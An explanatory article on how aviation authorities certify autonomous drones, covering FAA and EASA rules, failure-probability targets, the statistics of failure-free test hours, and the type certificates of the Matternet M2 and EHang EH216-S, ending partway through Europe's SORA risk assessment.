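# Certification and flight validation of autonomous drones and drone traffic management

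## How aviation authorities decide that an aircraft can be trusted

A drone is an aircraft that flies with no pilot on board. The drone, its control station, radio links and supporting equipment make up an unmanned aircraft system (UAS). Drones began as military machines and hobbyists' models, and companies now use them to inspect power lines, spray crops and deliver parcels. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation authority of the United States, reported in its *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) that more than 860,000 drones were registered by August 2024. Its counterpart in Europe is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

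Most drones fly within sight of a person who steers them clear of people, buildings and other aircraft. Longer trips require flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the drone. The drone's software then has to hold the route, keep away from other aircraft and cope with a lost radio link. Where many drones share the same low airspace, networked services known as UAS traffic management (UTM) also have to keep their flights apart. Before an authority permits any of this, it needs evidence of safety. Certification is the authority's formal finding that a product or operation meets the requirements. Part of the evidence comes from flight validation, in which engineers fly the real system in real conditions to show that it does what its use requires.

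### Approving a design, an aircraft, an operator and a flight

Authorities approve designs, factories, aircraft and operating companies separately, because a careless factory can build a sound design badly and an incompetent company can end up operating a sound aircraft. Part 21 of the US aviation regulations provides for three certificates, which the FAA explains in *Certification*.

The type certificate covers the design, including the engines, propellers and control station. According to a 2020 FAA policy on drones, the agency must find that the design and manufacture are sound, that the aircraft performs properly and that it meets the minimum standards before issuing one. The FAA's *How it Works* describes seven phases for obtaining this certificate, starting with a briefing on the proposed aircraft. A production certificate permits a manufacturer to build copies of the approved design,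 and the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system before granting it. The holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft without further proof, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*.

An airworthiness certificate is issued for an individual aircraft and means that the aircraft matches its approved design, if it has one, and is in a condition to fly safely. A standard certificate carries few restrictions and allows work for hire, but it requires a type certificate, which most drones lack. Special certificates restrict use, often severely. Drone makers mostly hold the experimental kind, for purposes such as research, crew training and market surveys.

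A delivery company needs further approvals for itself and for its flights. It must complete the five phases of air carrier certification under Part 135, the rules for small commercial carriers, as the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains. By law, the company must be properly equipped and able to operate safely. Seven drone operators had been certified by the time of the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). A certified carrier can start deliveries only after the FAA issues it operations specifications for a particular area.

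Few drones go through the whole certification process, because the law lets them skip parts of it. Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones, took effect in August 2016 and requires no airworthiness certificate. In return, the drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, generally stay below 400 feet and remain in its pilot's sight. The FAA justifies this with what it calls a safety continuum, in which its oversight becomes more rigorous as the risk to the public rises. A light aircraft with nobody on board is at the low end.

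Anyone who wants to go beyond those limits without full certification needs a waiver or an exemption, a case-by-case permission to depart from a rule after showing safety another way. A waiver lifts a condition of Part 107, such as the requirement to keep the drone in sight. An exemption lifts rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board, including general operating, pilot licensing and air carrier rules. Separately, Section 44807 of the US transport code lets the FAA excuse a drone from airworthiness certification.

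The FAA may grant a Part 107 waiver if it finds that the operator can conduct the proposed flight safely under the waiver's terms. By December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. FAA officials told the GAO that they must assess each application individually because there are no common standards for testing or using the technology that helps drones avoid other aircraft. In the GAO's *Drones* (2023), more than half of 15 industry groups said the FAA had not made clear what it looks for, and some had received conflicting answers from different offices. As of its latest update, the GAO still listed its recommendation on this point as open.

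In *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries*, the FAA expected type certificates to replace the Section 44807 exemptions that delivery companies rely on. By 2025 it was arguing that type certification suits drones badly, because a manufacturer may build a model for only a few months before moving to the next version. Its proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight, Part 108, would instead accept a manufacturer's showing that a drone meets industry standards, which serve as a means of compliance (an agreed method of showing that a requirement is met). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under government review four days before its legal deadline of 7 December. Case-by-case approval continues until a final rule takes effect.

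### How bad, and how often

All these approvals depend on a judgement about what could go wrong. For large airliners, the FAA circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ranks failure conditions, meaning states of the aircraft that result from failures or design errors, by how severe their consequences are. The more severe the consequences, the rarer the condition must be.

| Class | Consequence | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
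|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
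| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less (one in a billion) |

The last figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the supersonic airliner Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they set a ceiling of one per ten million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one in a billion hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed by these methods have had an acceptable record in service.

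Meeting the numerical target is not enough. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated probability below one in a billion does not count if experience indicates that the event can happen. Failure data are seldom precise, and the FAA accepts a result within a factor of three of the target.

How much of this scale applies to drones depends on what a drone can hit or carry. Taken literally, the definitions would classify a crash that kills one bystander as hazardous, and a collision that brings down a small aeroplane with two people on board as catastrophic. A parcel drone over farmland poses far less risk than an electric air taxi carrying passengers over congested areas, for which EASA plans to apply the full one-in-a-billion figure, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

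### The parts of an autonomous drone that need evidence

The drone first has to navigate, which means knowing its position, usually from satellites and motion sensors, and holding its planned route. An error in either can put it over a crowd or into a building. Its control link to the ground can also fail, as any radio link can, so the evidence has to cover how often the drone loses contact and what it does by itself afterward.

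A detect and avoid (DAA) system finds other aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them, as a pilot would by sight. Most of the waivers the GAO examined rely on ADS-B, a radio broadcast of an aircraft's satellite-derived position. US rules do not require ADS-B equipment on gliders, balloons, or crop dusters and helicopters that stay low and outside certain controlled airspace. A drone needs cameras, microphones or radar to find aircraft that are not broadcasting.

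Perception software recognises aircraft, people or landing spots in raw images and sound. Engineers increasingly build it from learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. The remaining part is traffic services, which run largely on computers outside the drone. Operators can use them to remove overlaps between planned flights before take-off and to receive data about other aircraft in the air. A fault in one service could affect many drones at once, and the FAA has proposed regulating the service providers separately from the aircraft.

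### Why software needs more than tests

Probability targets suit parts that wear out, because engineers can run a batch of motors until they break and estimate the failure rate. Software doesn't wear out, as NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its faults are design mistakes that are present from the start and appear when an input triggers them. A backup computer running the same program would receive the same input and fail in the same way.

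Testers can try everything in a simple system, but the FAA concedes that they may be unable to list all the states of a complex one or run all the tests it would need. The circular therefore allows applicants to rely on design assurance (which it calls "development assurance"), meaning confidence gained by controlling and documenting how people specify, build and check a system. The more severe a malfunction would be, the stricter this process must be.

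Two industry standards describe most of the work. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers start from the functions and their hazards, write requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and then verify that the design meets them. DO-178C covers software. It has five levels, from A, where a malfunction could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, the developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check that code.

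The weakness of this approach is that it yields no failure rate. A Level A program comes with a record of careful work, but nobody can convert that record into a rate such as one failure in a billion hours. The FAA applies its probability figures only to hazards that can be controlled statistically, and relies on the assurance process to deal with design mistakes. The main argument for accepting this is the service record of airliners, but that record comes overwhelmingly from conventional code on aircraft with trained crews. A neural network has no line of code to trace to a requirement, and EASA and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have begun drafting rules to address this.

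### Kinds of test evidence

Tests still matter, and they differ in how much of the real world they include. Simulation runs the drone's software against a computer model of the aircraft, its sensors and its surroundings. It is cheap and safe and can run faster than real time, but small mismatches between the model and reality can make a controller that worked well in simulation fail in real flight.

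A hardware-in-the-loop test puts the real flight computer, sometimes with real sensors or motors, on a bench and feeds it simulated signals. It can expose timing, wiring or processor-load faults that a pure simulation misses, but the air and the obstacles are still simulated.

In a flight test, engineers fly the real aircraft and measure what it does. The wind and sensor noise are real, but every hour costs money, and the test team chooses the place, the weather and the hazards.

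Service experience is the record of how the same system, or a closely similar one, has performed in everyday use. It includes events that no test team planned for, but it accumulates only after an authority has let the system fly.

The FAA allows an applicant to show that equipment works by test, by analysis, or by comparable service experience if that experience is valid for the new installation. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, it wants close similarity between the old and new installations in both design and operating conditions. This is hard for drone makers, who change their designs every few months and so weaken the claim that last year's record still applies. Accident data are also limited. Federal accident investigators told the GAO that, of 37 US drone investigations since 2006, five involved a collision with a crewed aircraft. That count is low, but most drones in that period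 stayed within their pilots' sight.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli show that this describes software well if it receives many inputs per hour, K of them, each with the same tiny chance p of triggering a fault; the rate is then λ = Kp. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is

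e^(−λn).

Now suppose that n hours have in fact passed without one. If λ were high, so clean a run would have been unlikely. To reach 95% confidence, an analyst rejects every value of λ that gave the clean run less than a 5% chance. The border lies where

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

A thousand hours without failure therefore show only that the rate is below 0.003 per hour, or about one failure in 330 hours. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 10 hours a day, collects 1,000 hours daily and would need three million days, or about 8,200 years. The same fleet could show that it meets the milder targets much sooner.

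| Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 drones flying 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Testing alone can thus support the target for major failures, given enough time and a large fleet, but not the targets for the two classes in which people die. The flight hours that the FAA requires of a small delivery drone before type certification are much nearer the top of this table than the bottom. The bound is also only an upper limit and does not show how far below it the true rate lies, so an excellent system and a decent one can have the same failure-free record.

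A single failure in the same n hours raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then corrects the fault, the earlier hours, strictly speaking, apply to a different program. Engineers have tried to get around this by fitting a trend to the falling failure rate as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tested this method on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of correction. If that trend were extended to a flight-control system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the estimated wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

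Faster testing can shorten the trial enough for a system that rarely receives input, but not for a flight controller. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could be tested in 16 days, at a tenth of a second per test. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, and the same calculation gives more than a million years. Many computers running simulations in parallel can now accumulate hours far faster than any fleet can fly, and the arithmetic of 3/n applies to those hours too. But the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to real flight only if the simulator presents the same hazards in the same proportions, which needs separate evidence. Similarly, a clean record of real flights over a desert test range bounds the failure rate only over that range. Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, concludes in *The Problems of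 Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Designers can still divide the burden between a complex function and a simpler, trusted monitor that watches it during flight and switches to a safe fallback when it fails, an approach called runtime assurance. If the function fails at most once in 10,000 hours, which the fleet above could show in a month, and the monitor misses at most one such failure in 100,000, then multiplying the two gives at most one missed failure in a billion hours. The multiplication holds only if the monitor's misses are independent of the failures it should catch, and fog that blinds a camera may also blind the monitor that checks it. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Butler and Finelli found the same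 obstacle when separate teams write versions of the same program, because no feasible experiment can establish that the versions fail independently at these very low rates.

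## Two pilotless aircraft with type certificates: Matternet M2 and EHang EH216-S

In September 2022 the FAA issued a type certificate for the M2, a four-rotor delivery drone made by the Californian company Matternet. Matternet said it was the first for a non-military unmanned aircraft in the United States. In October 2023 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certified the EH216-S, a pilotless air taxi for two passengers made by EHang, a company in Guangzhou. The FAA relied mainly on a long run of flights without a failure, while the CAAC checked the much heavier EH216-S against a list of technical requirements.

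### Why the FAA treated the M2 as a "special class"

The M2 weighs 29 pounds, including its maximum payload of 4 pounds, according to the FAA rule that sets its noise limits. It can fly 20 kilometres. Matternet and the parcel company UPS launched the first paid drone deliveries in the United States in 2019, as O'Connor reported in *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*. They operated under an exemption because the drone did not have a type certificate yet.

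Most applicants for a type certificate must meet existing FAA standards for their category of aircraft, such as small aeroplanes or large helicopters. Gliders, airships and other unusual types have no complete set of standards. For these "special classes", Section 21.17(b) of the US aviation regulations lets the FAA apply suitable parts of the existing standards or write criteria that give an equivalent level of safety.

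The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for the Flytrex FTX-M600P, a 34-pound delivery drone, explain why the agency put drones in this group. The existing standards are designed for aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit and prescribe instruments for that pilot. They also require the manufacturer to verify an aircraft component by component. The FAA decided that, for a drone this small and simple, testing the whole aircraft would achieve the same safety objective.

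The FAA published proposed criteria for ten drones on the same day in November 2020, and its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for the M2 follow the same template as those for Flytrex. The FAA issued final criteria for the M2 in February 2022. Three weeks later, it published those for the Wingcopter 198, a 53-pound delivery drone, in the Federal Register, along with replies to 15 commenters. In its replies, the agency defended a method that it was also applying to the M2.

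Only drones that the FAA considers low-risk may use the method. *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, lists the conditions. The pilot must be able to intervene through a control link, and one pilot may supervise at most 20 drones. The drone must stay below 400 feet and out of known icing. It may fly over people but not over open-air crowds. Its kinetic energy may not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds, roughly that of a 1.5-tonne car moving at 24 km/h. A fully loaded Wingcopter at its top cruising speed of 70 knots has about 11,500 foot-pounds.

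### What the design must include

An applicant starts by writing a concept of operations, which describes the work the drone will do, the weather and airspace it will fly in, the crew's duties and the people it will fly over. The FAA uses this document to decide what the applicant must test and which limits go into the flight manual. An applicant can therefore do less testing by seeking approval for fewer conditions. For example, an applicant that does not seek approval for rain need not show that the drone survives it, but the manual must then prohibit flight into rain and the applicant must provide a way to avoid it.

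The 2020 proposals covered the whole UAS. In July 2021 the FAA decided that the type certificate would cover only the aircraft, and that the control station, radio links and other ground equipment would be assessed later, when each operation is approved. The company must still specify the minimum performance of that equipment and run its tests with equipment that meets the specification but does not exceed it, so that it cannot pass with a better radio than its customers would use. The certified design still excludes the ground station from which one pilot supervises 20 drones.

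The FAA requires the company to test all software that could affect safe operation, control every version of it, and record defects and changes. EASA suggested also requiring a structured development process for critical software, and two individuals asked for DO-178C, the airliner software standard. The FAA declined both requests. It would accept DO-178C as one option, but it considered an inspection of the development process too detailed for a low-risk aircraft when the flight test would evaluate the whole system.

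This decision replaces most of the design assurance for software with flight testing, which seldom exposes rare faults. The FAA justified it on the grounds that a crash of such a drone would do limited harm. It did not argue that flight testing finds software errors as well as a controlled development process does.

For cyber security, the applicant must identify, assess and reduce the risk that someone interferes with the drone electronically. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, wanted specific protection against jamming and faking of satellite navigation signals. The FAA said its criteria already covered both, and that it preferred to prescribe the result and leave the method to the manufacturer.

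If the control link fails, the drone must immediately carry out a safe action chosen in advance: continue on a set path, circle, land or end the flight. The flight manual must state this action and the minimum link strength for take-off. The FAA does not consider a drone that follows this plan to have lost control, even though nobody is controlling it from the ground. ALPA asked the FAA to treat navigation failures the same way. The FAA considered degraded navigation less worrying than a degraded link, but it requires a test showing that a drone without satellite signals stays under control and within its area.

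The FAA defines a flight-essential part as one whose failure could end the flight or cause an unrecoverable loss of control. The company must list these parts, including batteries, and set mandatory maintenance or replacement intervals for them. The FAA does not require anyone to make such a part fail in flight, because the result is already known, as it would be for the main spar of an aeroplane's wing. ALPA also wanted the FAA to apply the airliner rule on system safety, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA refused, citing the drone's smaller size and lower complexity.

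### The durability and reliability test

Most of the evidence comes from what the FAA calls durability and reliability testing. *FAA certifies Matternet M2* (Muir, 2020) reported that Matternet received permission to begin this testing in May 2020. Despite the article's title, the FAA did not certify the drone until more than two years later. In the testing, the company flies the drone for an agreed number of hours on routes like those its customers will use, and no flight may end in failure.

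Failure has a broad meaning here. Four outcomes count:

- Loss of flight, where the drone cannot complete its flight as planned, up to and including the planned landing. A collision counts, and so does a parachute descent outside the operator's recovery zone.
- Loss of control, such as a spin or an uncommanded change of attitude that could lead to a crash.
- Loss of containment, where the drone strays appreciably from its path or its area.
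- An emergency landing outside the recovery area.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected to this last item. Some drones monitor their own health and land early when they detect a problem, and the coalition argued that such a safe landing should not invalidate the test. The FAA disagreed, and when an individual asked what percentage of failures was acceptable, it answered that none was. The rule makes failures easy to count, but it treats a precautionary landing in an empty field like a crash, which could discourage companies from designing drones to land early.

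Several other rules stop a company from making the test easier than real service. Once an aircraft begins testing, the company must report every flight that aircraft makes. The company may not do more maintenance than the manual prescribes. Flying the drones must not require exceptional skill, and the drones must go through the roughest handling and transport that the company will allow its customers.

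ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), an industry standard that quotes the FAA's means of compliance in force when it was drafted, sets out how the flights are divided. At least three drones must take part, all built to a fixed configuration of hardware and software. The minimum programme includes three flights at 105% of maximum take-off weight, three at the extremes of balance, three at each end of the temperature range and, if the company wants approval for night operation, three at night. The drone must fly at its wind limit at least once. If one pilot is to supervise ten drones, ten must fly a complete mission together at least once.

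These minimums are small. Three flights without a failure in a given condition rule out only failure rates above 63% per flight at 95% confidence, because a drone that failed 63% of the time would still complete all three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The tests at the limits show that the design can work there, but the statistical evidence of reliability has to come from the routine hours.

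Engineers also cause failures on purpose. In these tests, the FAA requires only that the drone stay under control and within its area. ASTM's minimum is one successful demonstration for each type of failure, or one for each phase of flight where the phase matters.

| Failure | How the test team causes it | What the drone or system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | Switches off at least one motor by remote command at a critical moment, at maximum weight | Return or reach another recovery zone, or descend safely, for example by parachute |
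| Control link | Cuts it during take-off, landing and the changes to and from forward flight | Begin the planned fail-safe action by itself |
| Satellite navigation | Cuts it in the same phases and close to a boundary | Begin the planned fail-safe action by itself |
| Control surface, on drones that have them | Locks it at full deflection | Stay in controlled flight or start an emergency descent |
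| Control station | Switches off its power during an automated flight | Begin the planned fail-safe action by itself |
| Several drones under one pilot | Triggers failures in at least three at once | Tell the pilot which drone needs manual control |

Further tests must show that the pilot can regain a lost link, change the route in flight, end the flight safely, and abort a take-off or landing. The company must also show by test how long the airframe lasts under repeated loads, and that the drone remains controllable at 5% above its maximum weight.

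The ability to detect and avoid other aircraft is optional, and a company must demonstrate it only if it requests approval for it. A helicopter operator and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members fly low over fields, wanted it to be compulsory. The FAA replied that there are several ways to reduce collision risk, including limits on where the drone may fly, and that the pilot's ability to re-route the drone was enough for the design. A drone can therefore hold a type certificate without its own equipment for detecting other aircraft. Matternet's chief executive, Andreas Raptopoulos, mentioned automated "see and avoid" cameras on the M2 in Aerospace America's *Matternet manufactures M2 drone for deliveries in health care, other industries*. He added that operators had so far monitored the flights, ready to take over.

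### How many hours, and what they prove

The criteria don't specify a number of hours. The FAA sets the number for each project in a means of compliance, a document that ASTM's standard describes as available to applicants. ASSURE recommended that the FAA make this document public so that companies could plan their tests before applying.

The FAA first proposed to tie the required flight hours to population density. A drone that had passed the test for a given density could not have flown over denser areas. By 2022 the agency had dropped this plan, because density figures are based on where people live, which can differ from where they are when a drone flies over. A route through a city may follow an empty greenway, and an industrial district with few residents may be crowded during working hours. The hours now depend on the operating environment in the concept of operations. The FAA says,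 for example, that a drone spraying crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. Weight matters mainly because of the limit on kinetic energy and the requirement to fly at the heaviest and lightest loads. ASSURE describes the new basis as a "reliability category" and reports that the switch disrupted applicants' budgets and test plans.

Hogan Lovells, Matternet's law firm, writes in *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification* that the M2's testing involved "thousands of flights". The zero-failure bound works per flight as well as per hour. If the formal test included 3,000 flights and no failures, the true failure rate is below one in 1,000 flights at 95% confidence. With 9,000 flights, the bound would be one in 3,000. A delivery service making 1,000 flights a day could lose a drone every day at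 a rate of one in 1,000, or every three days at one in 3,000. The real rate may be much lower.

Most lost drones hurt nobody, so an analyst estimating the risk to people would need more than the bound on the failure rate. They would also need to know how many people are under the route, how often a falling 29-pound drone would hit one of them, and how severe the injuries would be. An individual commenter asked the FAA whether the test was meant to meet a numerical safety objective. The agency gave no figure and answered that the applicant should demonstrate durability and reliability by successfully accumulating flight hours. The M2's certificate thus establishes that the aircraft flew a test programme the FAA considered long enough for its use, and that its failure rate is below a bound outsiders can only estimate.

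The Small UAV Coalition also wanted assurance that one failure would not reset the count to zero if the company found the cause and proved a remedy. The FAA gave no such assurance and said it did not intend to make analysis part of the process. It has a good statistical case, because earlier flights are weaker evidence about an aircraft that has since been repaired. But the policy is a heavy burden for a small company, which could have to repeat months of flying because of a minor fault late in the campaign.

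### Why so few drones have followed

Changes after certification also weaken the link between the test record and the aircraft on sale. EASA warned the FAA that requiring so many test hours would limit design changes. The FAA replied in 2022 that the ordinary rules for changing a certified design would apply and that it was still developing procedures for drones certified this way. In June 2025 the standards body ASTM opened *Revision of F3478-20 Standard Practice* (2025), partly to refine how much testing a design change should require. A new model needs a new application. Matternet now promotes the M3, a larger drone that carries 5 kilograms, but the 2022 certificate covers the M2.

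The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists twelve designs for which the agency has issued such criteria. Few of them have received type certificates. Airobotics received one in 2023 for its Optimus 1-EX, an automated drone for security and data collection. In 2026 Matternet still advertised itself in *M3 Drone* as the only drone delivery company with an FAA type certificate. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, applied in September 2018, but its final criteria did not take effect until February 2024, according to the FAA (2024). Wing had to extend its application because it had passed the three-year limit.

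ASSURE's researchers followed several manufacturers for 23 months through the certification process, which was originally estimated to take 90 days. One company withdrew after 20 months, and another had not started its demonstration flights after 25. Reviews of a single manual sometimes took more than three months. The FAA changed document templates while companies were filling them in, and it asked for detailed drawings of bought-in parts, which the parts' makers would not release. Many applicants had no background in aviation and did not expect to need a certified production system as well. One applicant with experience as a military supplier considered the burden excessive for a product classed as low-risk.

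The benefit was also modest. The type certificate lets any company with a Part 135 air carrier certificate fly the M2 without the exemption that delivery drones otherwise need. When Matternet obtained it, the legal authority for those exemptions was due to expire in September 2023, so the certificate was valuable protection in case the exemptions ended. Congress later extended that authority to 2033, so competitors could keep flying without a type certificate. Matternet added a production certificate in December 2022 (Crosby, 2022). The company still relies on some case-by-case permission, such as the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-00031*, which lets it depart from the small-drone rules.

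### The EH216-S: a certificate for carrying people

The EH216-S has 16 electric motors and propellers on eight arms and seats two passengers, who have no flight controls. It weighs up to 620 kilograms at take-off and can fly at 130 km/h. Its kinetic energy at that weight and speed is about 300,000 foot-pounds, twelve times the FAA's limit for the M2's route. A crash could also kill the passengers, even over unpopulated ground.

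The CAAC accepted EHang's application in January 2021. Like the FAA, it had no standards written for such an aircraft, so in February 2022 it published special conditions, which are airworthiness requirements for this design alone. They covered flight performance, structure, propulsion, onboard equipment, the data link and the ground control station. The CAAC issued the type certificate on 13 October 2023.

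In this approach the company and the authority agree on suitable evidence for each requirement. A load test on the ground can show that the airframe is strong enough. Laboratory tests can overheat or short-circuit a battery without endangering passengers. Flight tests then check the behaviour of the complete aircraft, including its response to failures. EHang carried out laboratory, ground and flight tests and reported more than 40,000 flights, including development flights.

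The aircraft can stay airborne for only about 25 minutes, so that total amounts to at most some 16,700 flight hours. Even if no flight had involved a failure and the design had never changed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 5,600 hours. Flight hours alone could not have come near demonstrating the rate of one in a billion that EASA plans to require of air taxis over congested areas.

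The type certificate alone did not permit paid passenger flights. EHang obtained an airworthiness certificate for an individual aircraft in December 2023 and a production certificate in April 2024. On 28 March 2025 the CAAC issued the first operator certificates for pilotless passenger aircraft, to EHang's own operating company and to Hefei Heyi Aviation, a joint venture. These certificates permit paid flights, starting with sightseeing from sites in Guangzhou and Hefei. The operators then ran trial flights there to prepare for regular service. Sightseeing is easier than the city taxi service for which EHang designed the aircraft, since the operator can choose a short route and fly it repeatedly under supervision.

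### Accumulated hours against itemised requirements

Testing requirements separately lets engineers establish very low failure probabilities, because they can combine the results. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the EH216-S's 16 motors fails once in 100,000 hours. One of them would then fail about once in 6,000 flight hours. If failures are independent, two would fail in the same 25-minute flight roughly once in 100 million hours. No flight programme could measure a rate that low, but engineers can estimate the single-motor rate from bench tests and calculate the rest. The calculation does not hold if the motors share a weakness, such as a software error that stops several at once or a battery that overheats beside its neighbour.

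The approach also depends on a complete list of hazards, because nobody writes a requirement or a test for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Long flying in realistic conditions can reveal an unforeseen hazard if it is common enough, which is the best argument for the FAA's method. For example, a loose connector or a software fault that appears every few hundred flights would probably have shown up in the M2's test campaign.

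Both authorities mixed the methods to some extent. The FAA made applicants deliberately shut down motors and cut links, and EHang flew a great deal. The authorities differ in which method they relied on most, and that choice follows from the harm a failure could cause. A bound of one failure in a few thousand flights may be tolerable for a 29-pound drone that mostly crosses rooftops and car parks, but it would be far too weak for an aircraft carrying people. Itemised requirements also make later changes easier to test. After replacing a motor, a company can identify the requirements affected and repeat those tests, whereas a record of flight hours has no obvious part to repeat.

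Neither certificate is an approval of learned perception. The FAA's criteria for the M2 and its sister designs set no requirements for training data or for how a neural network behaves on inputs unlike its training examples. A company seeking approval of a detect and avoid function must demonstrate it by test, and the same bound on failure-free results applies. Staff program the EH216-S's routes beforehand and supervise its flights from a ground centre, so much less depends on onboard perception.

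## Europe's approval of the operation: SORA and U-space

The type certificates of the M2 and the EH216-S each cover an aircraft design, but European aviation authorities more often approve an operation, meaning a particular company flying a particular drone in a particular kind of place. EU law sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the "open" category, mostly by small drones that the pilot can see, need no prior authorisation. The "certified" category covers carrying people or highly dangerous cargo and requires certification like that of crewed aircraft. Most BVLOS flights are in the "specific" category between them, where the operator assesses the risk and applies to the national authority for authorisation. The standard method for this assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

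SORA comes from JARUS, a group in which aviation authorities from many countries draft common rules for drones. The current version, 2.5, is set out in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), which lists contributors from the FAA, the CAAC, and companies such as Wing, Amazon, Zipline and Matternet. EASA adopted version 2.5 with some changes in September 2025, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

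The method aims for fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It also aims for less than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid other aircraft by sight, and less than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA chose these figures so that drones endanger uninvolved people no more than crewed aviation does.

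### Ground risk

SORA has ten steps. An example operation is a delivery drone 2 metres across, with a top speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), flying BVLOS below 120 metres over a suburb.

In step 1 the operator describes the operation and draws the space it needs. A contingency volume surrounds the planned route. If the drone strays into it, the crew can still bring the drone back or land it safely. Outside that is the ground risk buffer, where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. Under the simplest rule the buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so 120 metres in this case.

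EASA defines loss of control as a situation that no contingency procedure can handle or whose outcome depends on luck. This includes crashes and unplanned emergency terminations of the flight, but not safe contingency landings. In the FAA's reliability test, however, any emergency landing outside the recovery area is a failure. European designers therefore have less reason to avoid software that lands a drone early when it detects a fault.

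In step 2, the operator finds the highest population density under the flight or its buffer and looks up the intrinsic ground risk class. The table below gives this class for the three smallest drone sizes.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bystanders (controlled ground) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 (small farms) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
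| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 (suburb) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 (dense city) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 (crowds) | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The example drone is too big and too fast for the first column, so it scores 6. Promising to fly slowly would not lower the score, because the table uses the highest speed the crew could command.

Each point represents roughly a tenfold difference in risk. For illustration, suppose that a crash kills everyone within 20 square metres. A suburb with 5,000 people per km² has 0.005 people per square metre, so a crash kills 0.1 people on average. If the crew loses control λ times per hour, the target requires

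0.1 × λ < 10⁻⁶, so λ < 10⁻⁵,

or less than one loss of control in 100,000 hours. With a tenth as many people exposed, one in 10,000 hours would be enough. EASA's scores rest on a more detailed version of this model.

Step 3 lets the operator lower the score with mitigations:

- Sheltering earns one point if most people under the route are indoors and the drone could not break into a house, or two with stronger evidence.
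- Restricting flights to places or times with fewer people earns one or two.
- Watching the ground during the flight and keeping away from people earns one.
- A parachute, or another way of softening the impact, earns one or two. The operator must then recalculate the buffer, because a drone under a parachute drifts.

The example drone is light enough to claim sheltering, which lowers its ground risk class to 5. A parachute with medium-level proof would lower it to 4. An operation that still scores above 7 belongs in the certified category.

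### Air risk and the assurance level

Step 4 assigns an air risk class, from a to d, according to how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft. Class a is for airspace that crewed aircraft practically never use, such as a reserved zone. Away from airports and controlled airspace, low flights start in class b over countryside and class c over built-up areas. Class d is for airspace with frequent crewed traffic.

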